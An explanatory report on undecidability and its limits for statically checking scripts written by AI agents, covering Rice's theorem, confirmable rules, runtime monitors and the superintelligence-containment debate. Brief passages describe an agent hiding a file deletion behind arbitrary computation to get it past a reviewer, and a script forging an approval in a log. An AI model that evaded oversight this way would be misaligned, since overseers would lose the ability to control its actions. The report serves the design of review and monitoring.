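# Undecidability and the limits of static analysis of agent-written programs

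## What does a reviewer want to know about a script before it runs?

Static analysis is the practice of working out what a program may do by reading its code, without running it. Compilers depend on it, as do tools for finding bugs and security holes. Results that Alan Turing proved in 1936 and Henry Rice in 1951 imply that no analysis program can answer questions about behaviour correctly for every program. This limit now matters for AI agents, which are language models coupled to software that carries out the actions the models choose, because many agents act by writing programs. A person or another program has to decide whether that code may run, often from its text alone.

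In an older design, the model calls tools from a fixed list one at a time, with explicit arguments such as which file to delete or which page to fetch. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) proposed that agents act by writing Python code instead, so that one action containing a loop could replace many separate calls. Companies have since adopted the idea. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* turns an agent's tools into a programming interface and has the model write code against it. Anthropic describes the same approach and gives an example in which it cut the text passing through the model from 150,000 tokens (the units in which models read and write) to 2,000. The company adds that such code needs sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, an overhead that direct tool calls avoid.

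One reason to let agents write code is that they do better work that way. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared agents given a catalogue of fixed tools with agents given only a shell, the program through which a user types commands to an operating system. Agents with only the shell scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher on one benchmark of office tasks and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on another. The median shell call was 2 lines long on the first benchmark and 12 on the second. Loops, branches or other control flow appeared in 27.5% of calls on the first and 67.8% on the second. On the second benchmark, most of that control flow was in programs embedded inside the shell command, so a reviewer who understood only shell syntax would have missed it.

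Real use looks similar, at least among early adopters. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected about 2 million tool calls from developers who had agreed to public logging of their coding agents. More than 45% of the calls were shell commands, including file deletions and network requests. Agents do most of this without direct human supervision, according to Franco and Gershenson (2026) in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. The agent's software may not keep a record of what happened, either. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces a shell tool description in which the model is told that the tool does not track which files the shell touched.

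A *script* is a program of any length that an agent has written and submitted for execution. The *reviewer* decides whether the script may run, and can be a program, a language model, a person, or some combination. An *analyser* is a program that reads a script without running it and reports what the script could do.

### A script that deletes files and posts a report

The following Python script is short enough to read in full. The numbers on the left are not part of the code.

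```
1  import os, requests
2  region = "eu"
3  folder = os.environ["REPORT_DIR"]
4  names = os.listdir(folder)
5  for name in names:
6      if name.endswith(".tmp"):
7          os.remove(os.path.join(folder, name))
8  url = "https://" + region + ".example.com/log"
9  requests.post(url, json=names, allow_redirects=False)
```

Line 1 loads two libraries, one for operating system functions and one for web requests. Line 2 sets a constant. Line 3 reads a directory from REPORT_DIR, an environment variable (a named value that a program receives from its surroundings when it starts). The script's text doesn't contain this value. If the variable isn't set, the script stops at line 3 with an error.

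Line 4 fetches the names of everything in the directory. Lines 5 to 7 delete each file whose name ends in ".tmp". If a subdirectory has such a name, the delete call fails and the script stops before posting anything. Line 8 joins three pieces of text into an address, which is always `https://eu.example.com/log` because `region` is always "eu". Line 9 posts a summary of the directory, the list of names from line 4, to that address. Its last argument keeps the library from following a redirect to another host.

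An *effect* is an action visible outside the script, such as opening, writing or deleting a file, or sending a network request. Lines 4, 7 and 9 have effects. The other lines only move values about inside the script, apart from the library files that line 1 opens. A *trace* is the sequence of effects that one run produces. Suppose REPORT_DIR is `/srv/reports` and the directory holds `jan.csv`, `a.tmp` and `b.tmp`. The trace is then: list `/srv/reports`, delete `a.tmp`, delete `b.tmp`, post to `eu.example.com`. (The two deletions may come in either order, since `os.listdir` returns names in no fixed order.)

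*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses a formal version of the same idea. Its observer sees the forbidden operations and published values in order, then the final answer if there is one, but not the clock or the program's internal steps.

### Text, effects and purpose

Does the script contain a delete call? That is a question about the text, and a search settles it: yes, on line 7.

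Some of a reviewer's questions are about effects, such as which files the script can delete and which host it can contact. The host is `eu.example.com`, which a reader can work out from lines 2 and 8. The files are harder to identify. The script can delete any file that has a name ending in ".tmp" and sits directly inside the directory that REPORT_DIR names, provided it has permission. That answer is correct, but the reviewer may have wanted a list of the actual files.

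A reviewer also wants to know whether the script does what the user wanted, which the code alone can't show. Someone who asked for a tidy reports directory may welcome the deletions but be surprised that the script sent a list of file names off the machine. If another program keeps unsaved work in ".tmp" files, deleting them destroys that work. Baumann and colleagues describe a real case in which a user asked an agent to edit a README file, the agent started running installation commands, and the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Even a reviewer who knew exactly what those commands would install could not have learned from them that the user only wanted a text file changed.

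Franco and Gershenson also call danger partly subjective. A program may harm Bob but not Alice, or it may harm Eve while Alice and Bob agree that it is harmless. They therefore assume that someone has already identified a dangerous program, and ask whether an algorithm can recognise others that behave the same way. A reviewer can similarly start by turning the user's wishes into a rule about effects, such as "delete nothing outside `/srv/reports`". The reviewer still has to judge whether the rule captures those wishes. From here on, this report deals with questions about effects, such as whether a given script can break the rule.

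### Properties that an algorithm can check

A *textual property* is a property of the code as written. A *semantic property* depends only on what a script does, so two scripts with the same behaviour either both have it or both lack it. For example, `os.unlink` is Python's second name for `os.remove`. If line 7 used that name instead, every trace would stay the same and the script would still have the semantic property "can delete a file", but it would lose the textual property "contains a call to `os.remove`". Conversely, adding a delete call inside a branch that never executes changes the text but not the behaviour. The shell tool in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* refuses commands such as `rm -rf` by default, but that alone would not catch line 7, which deletes files without that command.

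"The same behaviour" can be defined in more than one way. Franco and Gershenson treat two programs as equivalent when they compute the same output from every input. That definition is too coarse for scripts that act on files, so the comparison has to be between their traces. Without lines 5 to 7, the example still returns nothing, but it no longer deletes anything.

A property is *decidable* for a class of scripts if some algorithm stops and correctly answers yes or no for every script in the class. Whether a script contains a call written as `os.remove` is decidable for all Python scripts, because an algorithm can parse the text, check each call and stop.

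A property is *confirmable* if some algorithm eventually returns yes for every script that has it and never returns yes for a script that lacks it. The algorithm may run forever on a script without the property. "Can delete a file" is confirmable. Each round, the algorithm starts simulating the script on another possible machine and runs every simulation a few steps further, returning yes when a deletion occurs. On the example, it succeeds once it reaches a machine whose REPORT_DIR holds a ".tmp" file. Pérez-Acle describes the evidence from such a search as the number of steps after which the forbidden action happens, which anyone can check by running the program for that long. If lines 5 to 7 were removed, the search would never end, although a person could easily see that the remaining six lines don't delete a file. Shortcuts help with particular scripts, but by the results of Turing and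 Rice, no set of shortcuts makes "can delete a file" decidable for all of Python.

### Sound and complete

An analyser that checks a script against a reviewer's rule, and either clears or refuses it, can go wrong in two ways. It can clear a script that breaks the rule, or refuse one that follows it.

Suppose the rule is "delete nothing outside `/srv/reports`". The example script can break it, since REPORT_DIR might be `/home/anna`. A crude analyser that clears any script whose text contains no path outside `/srv/reports` would clear this one, because its text contains no path at all. Clearing a script that can break the rule is a *miss*. An analyser is *sound* if it never misses, so this one is unsound.

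If the rule were instead "delete only files whose names end in '.tmp'", the example would keep it whatever the value of REPORT_DIR, because of the test on line 6. An analyser that refuses every script containing a delete call would still refuse the example. A refusal of, or warning about, a script that keeps the rule is a *false alarm*. An analyser is *complete* if it clears every script that keeps the rule, so this one is incomplete.

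Writers on bug finders sometimes swap these two words. Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, use "soundness" as above, for the ability to detect all errors of a certain class. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) uses it the same way, and calls a miss a "false negative" and a false alarm a "false positive". But lecture slides from POSTECH (2026), a Korean university, define an algorithm as sound when every bug it reports is real, meaning it raises no false alarms. Godefroid's deliberately provocative position paper, *The soundness of bugs is what matters* (2005), likewise calls real bugs "sound" and false alarms "unsound". Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between Sound and Unsound Static Analysis?* (2018) warns about this reversal.

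The terms swap because the meaning of "sound" depends on what an analysis claims. Smaragdakis (2016) observes that a sound static analysis typically catches all bugs, while a sound dynamic analysis, which watches a program run, warns only of true bugs. In his slides, he traces both uses to a single definition, that an analysis is sound if what it claims is true. Soundness therefore rules out misses if the claim is "this script keeps the rule", and false alarms if the claim is "this script has a bug". Pérez-Acle avoids the ambiguity by keeping separate lists of programs to permit and programs to forbid, and defining soundness for each. Here, the claim is always that the script keeps the rule, so "sound" means no misses and "complete" means no false alarms.

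### This run, every run, every script

"Which files will the script delete?" can still mean different things, depending on how much the answer has to cover.

Someone may be asking about this run, on this machine, now. The reviewer looks up REPORT_DIR, finds `/srv/reports`, lists the directory and answers `a.tmp` and `b.tmp`. This answer is exact, but it depends on facts that are not in the script, and it can go out of date. Another program may create `c.tmp` after the reviewer lists the directory but before line 4 executes.

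Or the question may be about every run on any input, where "input" includes environment variables, the contents of the disk and network responses. The answer about deletions then changes from two files to every ".tmp" file in every directory where the script has permission to delete. The answer about the host is still `eu.example.com`, because the address comes from constants in the text, while the directory comes from outside the script. The reviewer's answers therefore depend largely on where a script gets the values it passes to its delete calls and network requests.

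Finally, a reviewer may ask whether one method can answer a question for every script in a language. The impossibility results concern methods of this kind, and they don't prevent a reviewer from working out what a particular script, such as the nine lines above, can do. Asking about fewer inputs doesn't help much if the method must still handle every script, because the difficulty comes from the range of programs. Pérez-Acle judges his "never perform the forbidden action" rule on a single run with a single input, and his "always answer eventually" rule on every input. He proves that no checkable rulebook can certify exactly the compliant programs under either rule.

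A question about one script can also be as broad as a question about all scripts. For a one-line script that reads a file and executes whatever Python it finds there, asking what it does on every input amounts to asking what every Python script does. Franco and Gershenson prove undecidability both for one fixed agent given varying inputs and for one fixed input given to varying agents. They add that for inputs below any given length there are only finitely many cases, so a program could always answer correctly by looking up the answers in a finite table. But no algorithm can produce the table for every length.

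## Why can no algorithm say what every script will do?

The proof starts with the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop when run on a given input. This is a simpler question than which files a script deletes, but no algorithm answers it correctly for every program and input.

Suppose someone has written a function `halts(p, x)` that takes the text of a program `p` and an input `x`, and always finishes. It returns True if `p` would stop on `x`, and False if `p` would run forever. Anyone with this function could write the following program.

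```
1  def opposite(p):
2      if halts(p, p):
3          while True:
4              pass
```

Line 2 checks whether the program `p` would stop if given its own text as input. A program can take its own text as input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own source file. If the answer is True, lines 3 and 4 loop forever. If it is False, `opposite` stops.

Now let `d` be the full text of `opposite`, including the code of `halts`, and run `opposite` on `d`. If `halts(d, d)` returns True, `opposite` loops forever on `d`, so True was wrong. If it returns False, `opposite` stops on `d`, so False was wrong. Since `halts` must return one or the other, it can't exist. With any real analyser in place of `halts`, the same construction yields a program on which that analyser either answers wrongly or never finishes.

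Strachey (1965) published a version of this proof in a short letter to *The Computer Journal*. He wrote that he had never seen a proof in print, and that Turing had explained one to him in a railway carriage in 1953 but he had promptly forgotten the details.

### What Turing proved

*The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) supports Copeland's earlier observation that the problem got its name, and apparently its first statement, in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Textbooks usually credit the proof that it is undecidable to Turing's 1936 paper, which is slightly inaccurate. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) quotes several that do.

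In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing studied machines meant to print the digits of a number forever. He called a machine "circle-free" if it does keep printing digits forever, and showed that no machine can test for this. Suppose one could. Then a second machine, H, could go through all machine descriptions in numerical order, test each one, and print the first digit of the first circle-free machine, the second digit of the second, and so on. Every stage ends, so H is circle-free. Eventually H reaches its own description. The test must accept it, because H is circle-free, so H must now print a digit of its own output. But the instructions for computing that digit tell H to compute the same digit again, so H never prints another digit and isn't circle-free, which is a contradiction.

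Turing next proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol, such as 0, a result closer to a reviewer's concerns. If a machine E could do this, E would also make it possible to test whether any machine M prints infinitely many 0s. The test uses variants of M. The first prints a different mark in place of M's first 0, the second does so for the first two 0s, and so on. A machine G uses E to check M and each variant in turn, and prints a 0 whenever it finds one that never prints 0. G never prints 0 exactly when M prints infinitely many 0s, so applying E to G reveals whether M does. Repeating this for the digit 1 would complete a test for whether M is circle-free, and no such test can exist. As Lucas points out, both of Turing's problems are about what a machine outputs, not whether it halts. In the terms used here, whether a machine ever prints 0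 is a question about an effect.

### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953) extended the impossibility from particular questions to almost every question about what a program computes. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* states the result as "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". The classes are collections of confirmable sets of numbers, and "completely recursive" corresponds to decidable. Most students now meet the version about programs, which is given in the University of Bristol lecture notes *Rice's theorem*.

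Let φₚ be the function that program p computes. Its value φₚ(x) is p's output on input x, or undefined if p runs forever on x. Let C be a set of some, but not all, computable functions. *Then no algorithm decides, for every program p, whether φₚ belongs to C.* For example, C might be the set of computable functions that return 0 on input 0, or the set of those defined on every input.

To prove it, suppose that an algorithm A does decide this. Consider the function that has no value anywhere, which is what a program computes if it loops on every input, and assume for now that this empty function is not in C. Since C isn't empty, some program q computes a function in C. Take any machine M and input w, and write this program, with M and w as constants in its text:

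```
1  def t(x):
2      simulate(M, w)
3      return q(x)
```

If M halts on w, line 2 finishes and `t` returns whatever `q` returns, so `t` computes the same function as `q`, which is in C. If M doesn't halt on w, `t` never reaches line 3 on any input, so it computes the empty function, which is not in C. We can therefore tell whether M halts on w by running A on the text of `t`. Since `t` can be written mechanically without being run, and A always finishes, this would be an algorithm for the halting problem.

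If the empty function is in C, the same argument applies to the set of functions outside C. That set isn't empty either, and swapping A's answers gives an algorithm that decides it. An argument that turns an algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for another is called a *reduction*.

### From functions to files

Rice's theorem doesn't cover the property "deletes file F". A script that deletes F and one that doesn't can compute the same function, so no set C of functions separates them.

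It would also be wrong to assume that every question about a run must be undecidable. Slides from Harvey Mudd College separate questions about the language a machine recognises from structural ones, such as whether it ever uses more than 500 cells of its tape on a given input. An algorithm can settle that one. A machine confined to 500 cells has only finitely many configurations, so simulating it long enough will show it using a further cell, stopping, or repeating a configuration and therefore looping. "Deletes F" needs a proof of its own, and this script supplies it:

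```
1  import os
2  simulate(M, w)
3  os.remove("F")
```

Again M and w are constants. The script carries its own code for `simulate`, which only changes values inside the script. Assume F exists and the script has permission to delete it. If M halts on w, the script deletes F; otherwise it stays on line 2 forever and never deletes F. An analyser that decided, for every script, whether it deletes F would therefore solve the halting problem. The script reads no input, so this holds even for a single run.

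Pérez-Acle extends the construction to every rule that depends only on visible behaviour and that some scripts keep and others break. Suppose a script that runs forever without any visible action keeps the rule. The construction then takes a script that breaks the rule and runs a silent simulation of M on w before it. The combined script breaks the rule exactly when M halts. If the silent script breaks the rule instead, the same argument works with a script that keeps it. This gives a counterpart of Rice's theorem for effects, although it may still be possible to confirm violations of a rule when compliance can't be confirmed.

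Pérez-Acle lists what these proofs assume about the language. Programs are finite texts that an algorithm can recognise as valid, and each step of a run is deterministic and computable. Programs can simulate other programs with no fixed limit on time or memory. There is also a mechanical way to write constants into a template and to put a simulation in front of another program. Every Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any computation a Turing machine can perform, meets these conditions if it has an interpreter. Python needs only its loops and integers of unlimited size to meet them, so banning `exec`, which runs text as code, would not restore decidability. Every real computer has limited time and memory, and assuming such a limit makes the questions decidable, though this has a drawback.

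### A script that waits for a counterexample

The next script is ordinary code, not a simulated Turing machine, yet nobody knows whether it can break the rule "delete nothing outside `/srv/reports`".

```
1  import os
2  def is_prime(k):
3      return k > 1 and all(k % d != 0 for d in range(2, k))
4  n = 4
5  while any(is_prime(p) and is_prime(n - p) for p in range(2, n)):
6      n = n + 2
7  os.remove("/home/anna/notes.txt")
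```

The loop checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and continues as long as each one is the sum of two primes. The script reaches line 7 only if it finds one that is not. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that no such number exists. On a computer with unlimited memory, the script keeps the rule exactly when the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle, whose example this is, notes that nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so every feasible trial run will look harmless. An analyser that was right about every script would have to settle the conjecture.

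Pérez-Acle suggests the Collatz conjecture as a replacement, but it doesn't fit, because the construction needs a conjecture for which a finite calculation can confirm any counterexample. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. A counterexample could be a number whose sequence grows forever. The script would follow that sequence forever and never reach its delete call, so it would never break the rule even though the conjecture was false.

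In *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, Brossard (2026) bases the whole impossibility proof on searches like this. The proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm that determines whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. A theorem completed in 1970 shows that no such algorithm exists.

Brossard starts with a semantic property, a program e₀ that lacks it and a program e₁ that has it. For each polynomial equation, Brossard writes two programs that search for a solution. If they find one, the first then behaves like e₀ and the second like e₁. If there is no solution, both search forever and behave identically. A decider for the property would give the two programs different answers if the equation has a solution and the same answer if it has none, so it would solve Hilbert's problem. Unlike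 the usual proof of Rice's theorem, this one does not depend on whether a program that loops forever has the property. Brossard checked the proof with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

He also wrote the search as a single C program, `undecidable.c`, which takes a polynomial as its argument and stops if and only if it finds a solution. On x₁² − x₂² − x₃² − 1 it stops at (1, 0, 0). On x₁² + 1 it runs forever, since a square plus one is never zero. No analyser can correctly decide, for every polynomial a user might supply, whether the program stops. The file's name can mislead, because the answer is easy for many individual polynomials, and it is also easy to show that the program can stop on some input, as it does in the first example.

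Brossard presents the halting result as following from arithmetic instead of from a program that refers to itself. This is true of his own steps, but the one theorem he assumes, that Hilbert's problem is undecidable, has a proof that starts from the halting problem, as his table of dependencies shows. His construction therefore gives concrete programs to examine, but not an independent reason to believe the limit.

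### What the theorems leave open

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to textual properties such as "contains a call to `os.remove`", which is decidable but not trivial. Short summaries often overstate the theorem. Sakharov, for example, writes in the online encyclopedia MathWorld that it "basically states that only trivial properties of programs are algorithmically decidable". Because some useful textual properties are decidable, a reviewer can require one that guarantees the behaviour he wants, though this means rejecting some harmless scripts that lack it.

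The theorems show that every algorithm fails on some script, but they don't imply that any single script defeats every algorithm. The program `opposite` defeats the version of `halts` inside it, but another analyser may handle it correctly. Even for the Goldbach script, either a program that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer, though nobody knows which.

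Turing called a number satisfactory if it describes a circle-free machine. He wrote in a footnote that, although no general process exists for identifying these numbers, "it is often possible to show that certain classes of numbers are satisfactory". He also thought that, so far as anyone then knew, one could work out any given stretch of the list of circle-free machines, but that going far enough along the list would require an essentially new method. People who build analysers are in much the same position, since they can always extend a tool to cover more scripts but can never cover them all.

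The theorems also don't establish how many scripts are hard. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, observes that engineers reason successfully about their programs every day, and that writing one whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". Pérez-Acle's simulations on random programs support this view. This is reassuring about honest mistakes, but much less so about an agent that wants to get a deletion past a reviewer, since it can hide the deletion behind any computation it likes, as in the three-line script above.

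### Superintelligence and the same reduction

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), the paper CSER was answering, applies the reduction to machines far more intelligent than any human. It models such a machine as a program R whose input D is the state of the world. A function Harm(R, D) is supposed to determine whether running R on D will harm humans, and a second function, Control, blocks the run if so and allows it otherwise. The paper then defines a program, HaltHarm, that runs a Turing machine T on an input I and afterwards calls HarmHumans(), an operation that harms people and finishes. Like the script that deletes F, HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I, so no algorithm can compute Harm for every program and input.

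That much is correct, but the argument from there to containment is weaker. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine, that the world can supply it with any input, and that its programming language includes HarmHumans(), and they infer that the containment problem is incomputable. But a program can simulate every Turing machine without giving the simulated machines any way to perform a harmful operation. A Python interpreter that blocks every file and network operation is one example, and the proof about HaltHarm itself relies on the fact that running T harms nobody. Their conclusion holds for a machine that will carry out whatever program its input describes, including one that calls HarmHumans(). They give no reason to think that every superintelligence must do this.

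Much also depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define "containable". A machine counts as containable only if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise, so the strategy must be both sound and complete. Keeping the machine switched off contains it in the ordinary sense, and fails this definition only because it also blocks harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues consider isolating the machine completely, for instance in a Faraday cage (an enclosure that blocks radio signals), but object that this would forgo its enormous potential benefits. That objection may be right, but it concerns lost benefits and does not depend on the halting problem.

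The article is more careful than its 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. It adds that people can still predict some programs despite undecidability, and that approximate solutions may help. It concludes that, in the best case, "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" remains. But these errors can all be false alarms, as they are with a sound analyser, so the theorem doesn't force anyone to let a harmful program through.

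The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, is less precise than the article. It quotes Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the article, as saying that nobody could tell whether the containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the harmful AI, which would make the algorithm unusable. A reviewer can avoid this problem by rejecting a program if the algorithm gives no answer by a deadline, but will also reject some harmless programs.

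CSER's main objection is that designers choose which program to build. An AI "could be in principle engineered to not execute arbitrary subroutines", and the tasks people want done are not arbitrary either. CSER also points out that a person with pencil and paper can simulate any Turing machine, yet nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that restricting the program can't help, because problems such as epidemics and climate change need a Turing-complete language and the whole world as input. CSER's argument is stronger, since a Turing-complete language also contains plenty of predictable programs. But CSER doesn't show that anyone knows how to build a very capable AI that is predictable, and it concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

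Alfonseca and colleagues also make a stronger argument, which depends little on computability. They write that people run billions of programs without any guarantee, confident that they aren't in one of the troublesome cases, but doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, particularly one that adapts through machine learning. If a program's author is capable and hostile, experience with ordinary software is a poor guide to how often hard cases will occur. This is a good reason not to rely on a track record, but it doesn't rule out refusing to run whatever one cannot analyse.

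Haider has since used the halting problem, among other limits, to argue that complete control of advanced AI is unattainable. She defines complete control as full predictability of the AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements. But a program can meet a safety requirement without being fully predictable. Once line 7 is removed from the Goldbach script, anyone can see that it will never delete a file, even though nobody can predict whether it would ever stop if given unlimited memory.

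## Which rules can be checked before a run, and which only during it?

Nobody knows whether the Goldbach script will ever reach its delete call. If it does, anyone who runs it for long enough, with enough memory, will see the deletion that breaks the rule. If it doesn't, watching will never prove that, because the observer can't tell whether the next step will delete something. For many rules, watching a run can likewise reveal a violation but never prove that none will occur. A reviewer can often prevent violations of such a rule during the run, even when nobody could have ruled them out beforehand.

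### Watching can confirm a deletion but not its absence

No procedure can confirm "never deletes F" for every script that has this property, even among scripts that read no input. "Deletes F" is confirmable, because a procedure can simulate the script and answer yes if it deletes F. If another procedure could confirm "never deletes F", a reviewer could run both on the same script, alternating one step of each. Every script either deletes F or doesn't, so one of the procedures would eventually answer yes. The reviewer could then decide whether any such script deletes F, which the halting problem rules out.

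A procedure can confirm before a run that many scripts are harmless, such as those that only do arithmetic. But Pérez-Acle shows that any such procedure, if it is never wrong, fails to confirm infinitely many harmless scripts. If it missed only finitely many, adding those to it as a list would produce a procedure that confirms every harmless script and is never wrong, which is impossible.

### Secrets and unanswered requests

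Some rules are worse off, because no algorithm can confirm violations either. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 1 compares three rules:

- *Safety*: the script never performs a forbidden act, such as deleting F.
- *Confidentiality*: the script receives a secret, 0 or 1, and publishes the same sequence of values whichever it receives.
- *Response*: the script eventually answers every request, where requests are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on.

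*For safety, an algorithm can confirm violations but not compliance. For confidentiality and response, no algorithm can confirm either.* The paper is a preprint with a single author, but this proof is short enough to check by hand. It relies on the fact that no procedure can confirm, for every machine M and input w, that M never halts on w. (Running M confirms that it halts, so a procedure for the opposite would again give a decider.)

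For safety, the three-line script that simulates M on w and then deletes F is enough. It keeps the rule exactly when M never halts. Confidentiality needs two scripts, one for each side:

```
1  def leak(secret):
2      simulate(M, w)
3      publish(secret)
4
5  def stall(secret):
6      if secret == 1:
7          simulate(M, w)
8      publish(0)
```

`leak` publishes the secret if M halts. If M never halts, it publishes nothing for either secret and so keeps the rule. Confirming that `leak` complies would therefore confirm that M never halts, which no procedure can do for every M. `stall` publishes 0 immediately when the secret is 0, but when the secret is 1 it publishes 0 only if M halts. It therefore breaks the rule exactly when M never halts, so no procedure can confirm every violation either.

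This depends on the observer being unable to tell whether a script has stopped or is still working. His result doesn't cover a stricter rule that would also forbid the script from revealing the secret through its timing.

The difficulty also appears in his simulations on 2.2 million random programs. He ran each program with both secrets for a fixed number of steps and compared what it had published. Longer runs eventually eliminated the cases in which this test wrongly passed a leaky program. But at every program length, the test kept rejecting between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, however long the runs. The ones he examined, rejected at 1,024 and 4,096 steps, all published the same endless sequence at a different speed for each secret, so one run was ahead when the test stopped.

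The response rule needs another pair:

```
1  def answer_until(n):
2      if halts_within(M, w, n):
3          while True:
4              pass
5      return 0
6
7  def answer_late(n):
8      simulate(M, w)
9      return 0
```

The function `halts_within` simulates M on w for n steps, so it always finishes. If M never halts, `answer_until` answers every request. If M halts at step 500, for example, `answer_until` stops answering from request 500 onwards. So `answer_until` follows the rule exactly when M never halts. `answer_late` answers every request if M halts and none if it doesn't, so it follows the rule exactly when M halts.

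Pérez-Acle also proves that confidentiality and response are harder than safety, even given a device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts. The device would settle safety, because one could give it a program that searches for a deletion and stops on finding one. The other two rules would remain undecidable. The response rule "every request eventually gets an answer", for example, combines infinitely many halting questions.

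### What a finite record can settle

Theorem 2 in the same paper identifies which kinds of behaviour an algorithm can confirm. A *finite record* is a list of visible events for finitely many inputs, for example "on input 0, the script deletes F". A script matches the record if its run on each of those inputs begins with the listed events. Let C be a set of scripts defined by their visible behaviour alone. *C is confirmable exactly when some algorithm can list a set of finite records such that a script belongs to C if and only if it matches at least one of them.*

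If such a list exists, a program can confirm membership. It goes through the records, runs the script a few steps at a time on the inputs each record mentions, and answers yes at the first match.

The other half of the proof shows that a confirmable C must satisfy two conditions. The first is that if a script is in C, any script that does the same things and then more is also in C. Suppose instead that p is in C, but q, which does everything p does and then more, is not. We can then build a script that behaves like p while silently simulating M on w, and does the rest of what q does if M halts. This script is in C exactly when M never halts, so C can't be confirmable.

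The other condition is that a finite part of a script's behaviour must be enough to put it in C. This condition fails if some script p is in C but no script showing only a finite part of p's behaviour is. In that case, we can build a script that, on input n, simulates M for n steps, then goes silent if M has halted and runs p on n otherwise. If M halts, the script copies p on only finitely many inputs, so it is not in C. Again, the script is in C exactly when M never halts.

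"Deletes F" meets both conditions. "Never deletes F" fails because a script that does nothing satisfies the rule, but adding a step that deletes F breaks it. "Answers every request" fails because a finite record covers only finitely many requests. Under the confidentiality rule, doing more can either cause or repair a violation. A script that publishes 1 when the secret is 0, and nothing when the secret is 1, breaks the rule, but it would comply if it published 1 in both cases.

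This theorem has an older counterpart, the Rice–Shapiro theorem, which is about the functions that programs compute. If an algorithm can confirm that the function a program computes belongs to a set C, then a function belongs to C exactly when some finite part of it, a table of finitely many inputs and their outputs, does. The property "returns 0 on input 0" meets this condition, but "stops on every input" doesn't, because no finite table covers every input. Rice's theorem shows only that such properties are undecidable, while Rice–Shapiro also shows whether an algorithm might confirm that a program has the property or that it lacks it. Pérez-Acle's version extends this to effects such as deletions.

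### Wording a rule so that a run can confirm it

Based on Theorem 2, Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to make compliance depend on something the script visibly does. For example, "records an approval before any write" follows this advice, but the similar-sounding "never writes without approval" does not.

In a single run on a fixed input, where one approval covers all later writes, a script satisfies the rule "records an approval before any write" once it records an approval without having written anything, whatever it does next. A reviewer can therefore confirm compliance by running the script up to that point, before it writes. The rule "never writes without approval" also allows scripts that neither write nor record an approval. A script that has done neither so far may still write later, so watching it can confirm a violation but not compliance.

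Any script that satisfies the approval wording also satisfies the prohibition, so confirming the approval is enough to clear a script under both. However, harmless scripts with no approval step never get confirmed. A reviewer can reduce the number of such scripts by requiring every script to begin with an approval step.

Small changes to a rule's wording can undo the benefit. If every write needs its own approval, a script that has complied so far can still break the rule with a later write. If the rule has to hold on every possible input, no finite record can confirm that a script complies. This is why the named input is essential in one of Pérez-Acle's examples, a script that calls an audit function "on input 0". The script must also be unable to forge the approval. Otherwise it could write "approved" in a log, delete a whole folder, and still comply.

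| Rule | Can an algorithm confirm every script that keeps it? | Can an algorithm confirm every script that breaks it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never deletes F | No | Yes |
| Publishes the same values whatever the secret | No | No |
| Answers every request | No | No |
| Answers request 0 | Yes | No |
| Records an approval before any write, on a fixed input | Yes | No |
| Never writes without an earlier approval, on a fixed input | No | Yes |

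### Analysing, monitoring and rewriting

A *monitor* watches a script as it runs and blocks forbidden effects before they happen. A monitor on the Goldbach script would let the loop run and block the deletion on line 7 if the script ever reached it. The monitor only has to check the file name in the call about to run, so it works whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. He showed that, because such a mechanism can use only what has happened so far in the current run, it can enforce only *safety properties*. These are rules that each run keeps or breaks regardless of other runs, and for which every violation occurs within a finite number of steps. Access control is one example. Preventing information flow is not a safety property,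 because whether a published value reveals a secret depends on what the program would have published if the secret had been different. A guarantee that everyone waiting for a resource eventually gets it is not one either, because access could always come later. Adding a maximum waiting time makes it a safety property, because a monitor can detect when the time has run out.

A monitor can also base its decisions on earlier steps. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, a monitor needs only two states, one before any read and one after. Suppose that listing a directory counts as reading, but loading a library doesn't. The monitor would then stop the nine-line report script at line 9, when the script tries to post the list of names. By then the script would already have deleted the ".tmp" files, so a monitor can leave a job half done even when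 it prevents the forbidden step.

Schneider adds that some safety properties have no monitor. An example is a rule against publishing the text of any program that runs forever. Each violation happens at a definite step, but a monitor would have to solve the halting problem to detect it.

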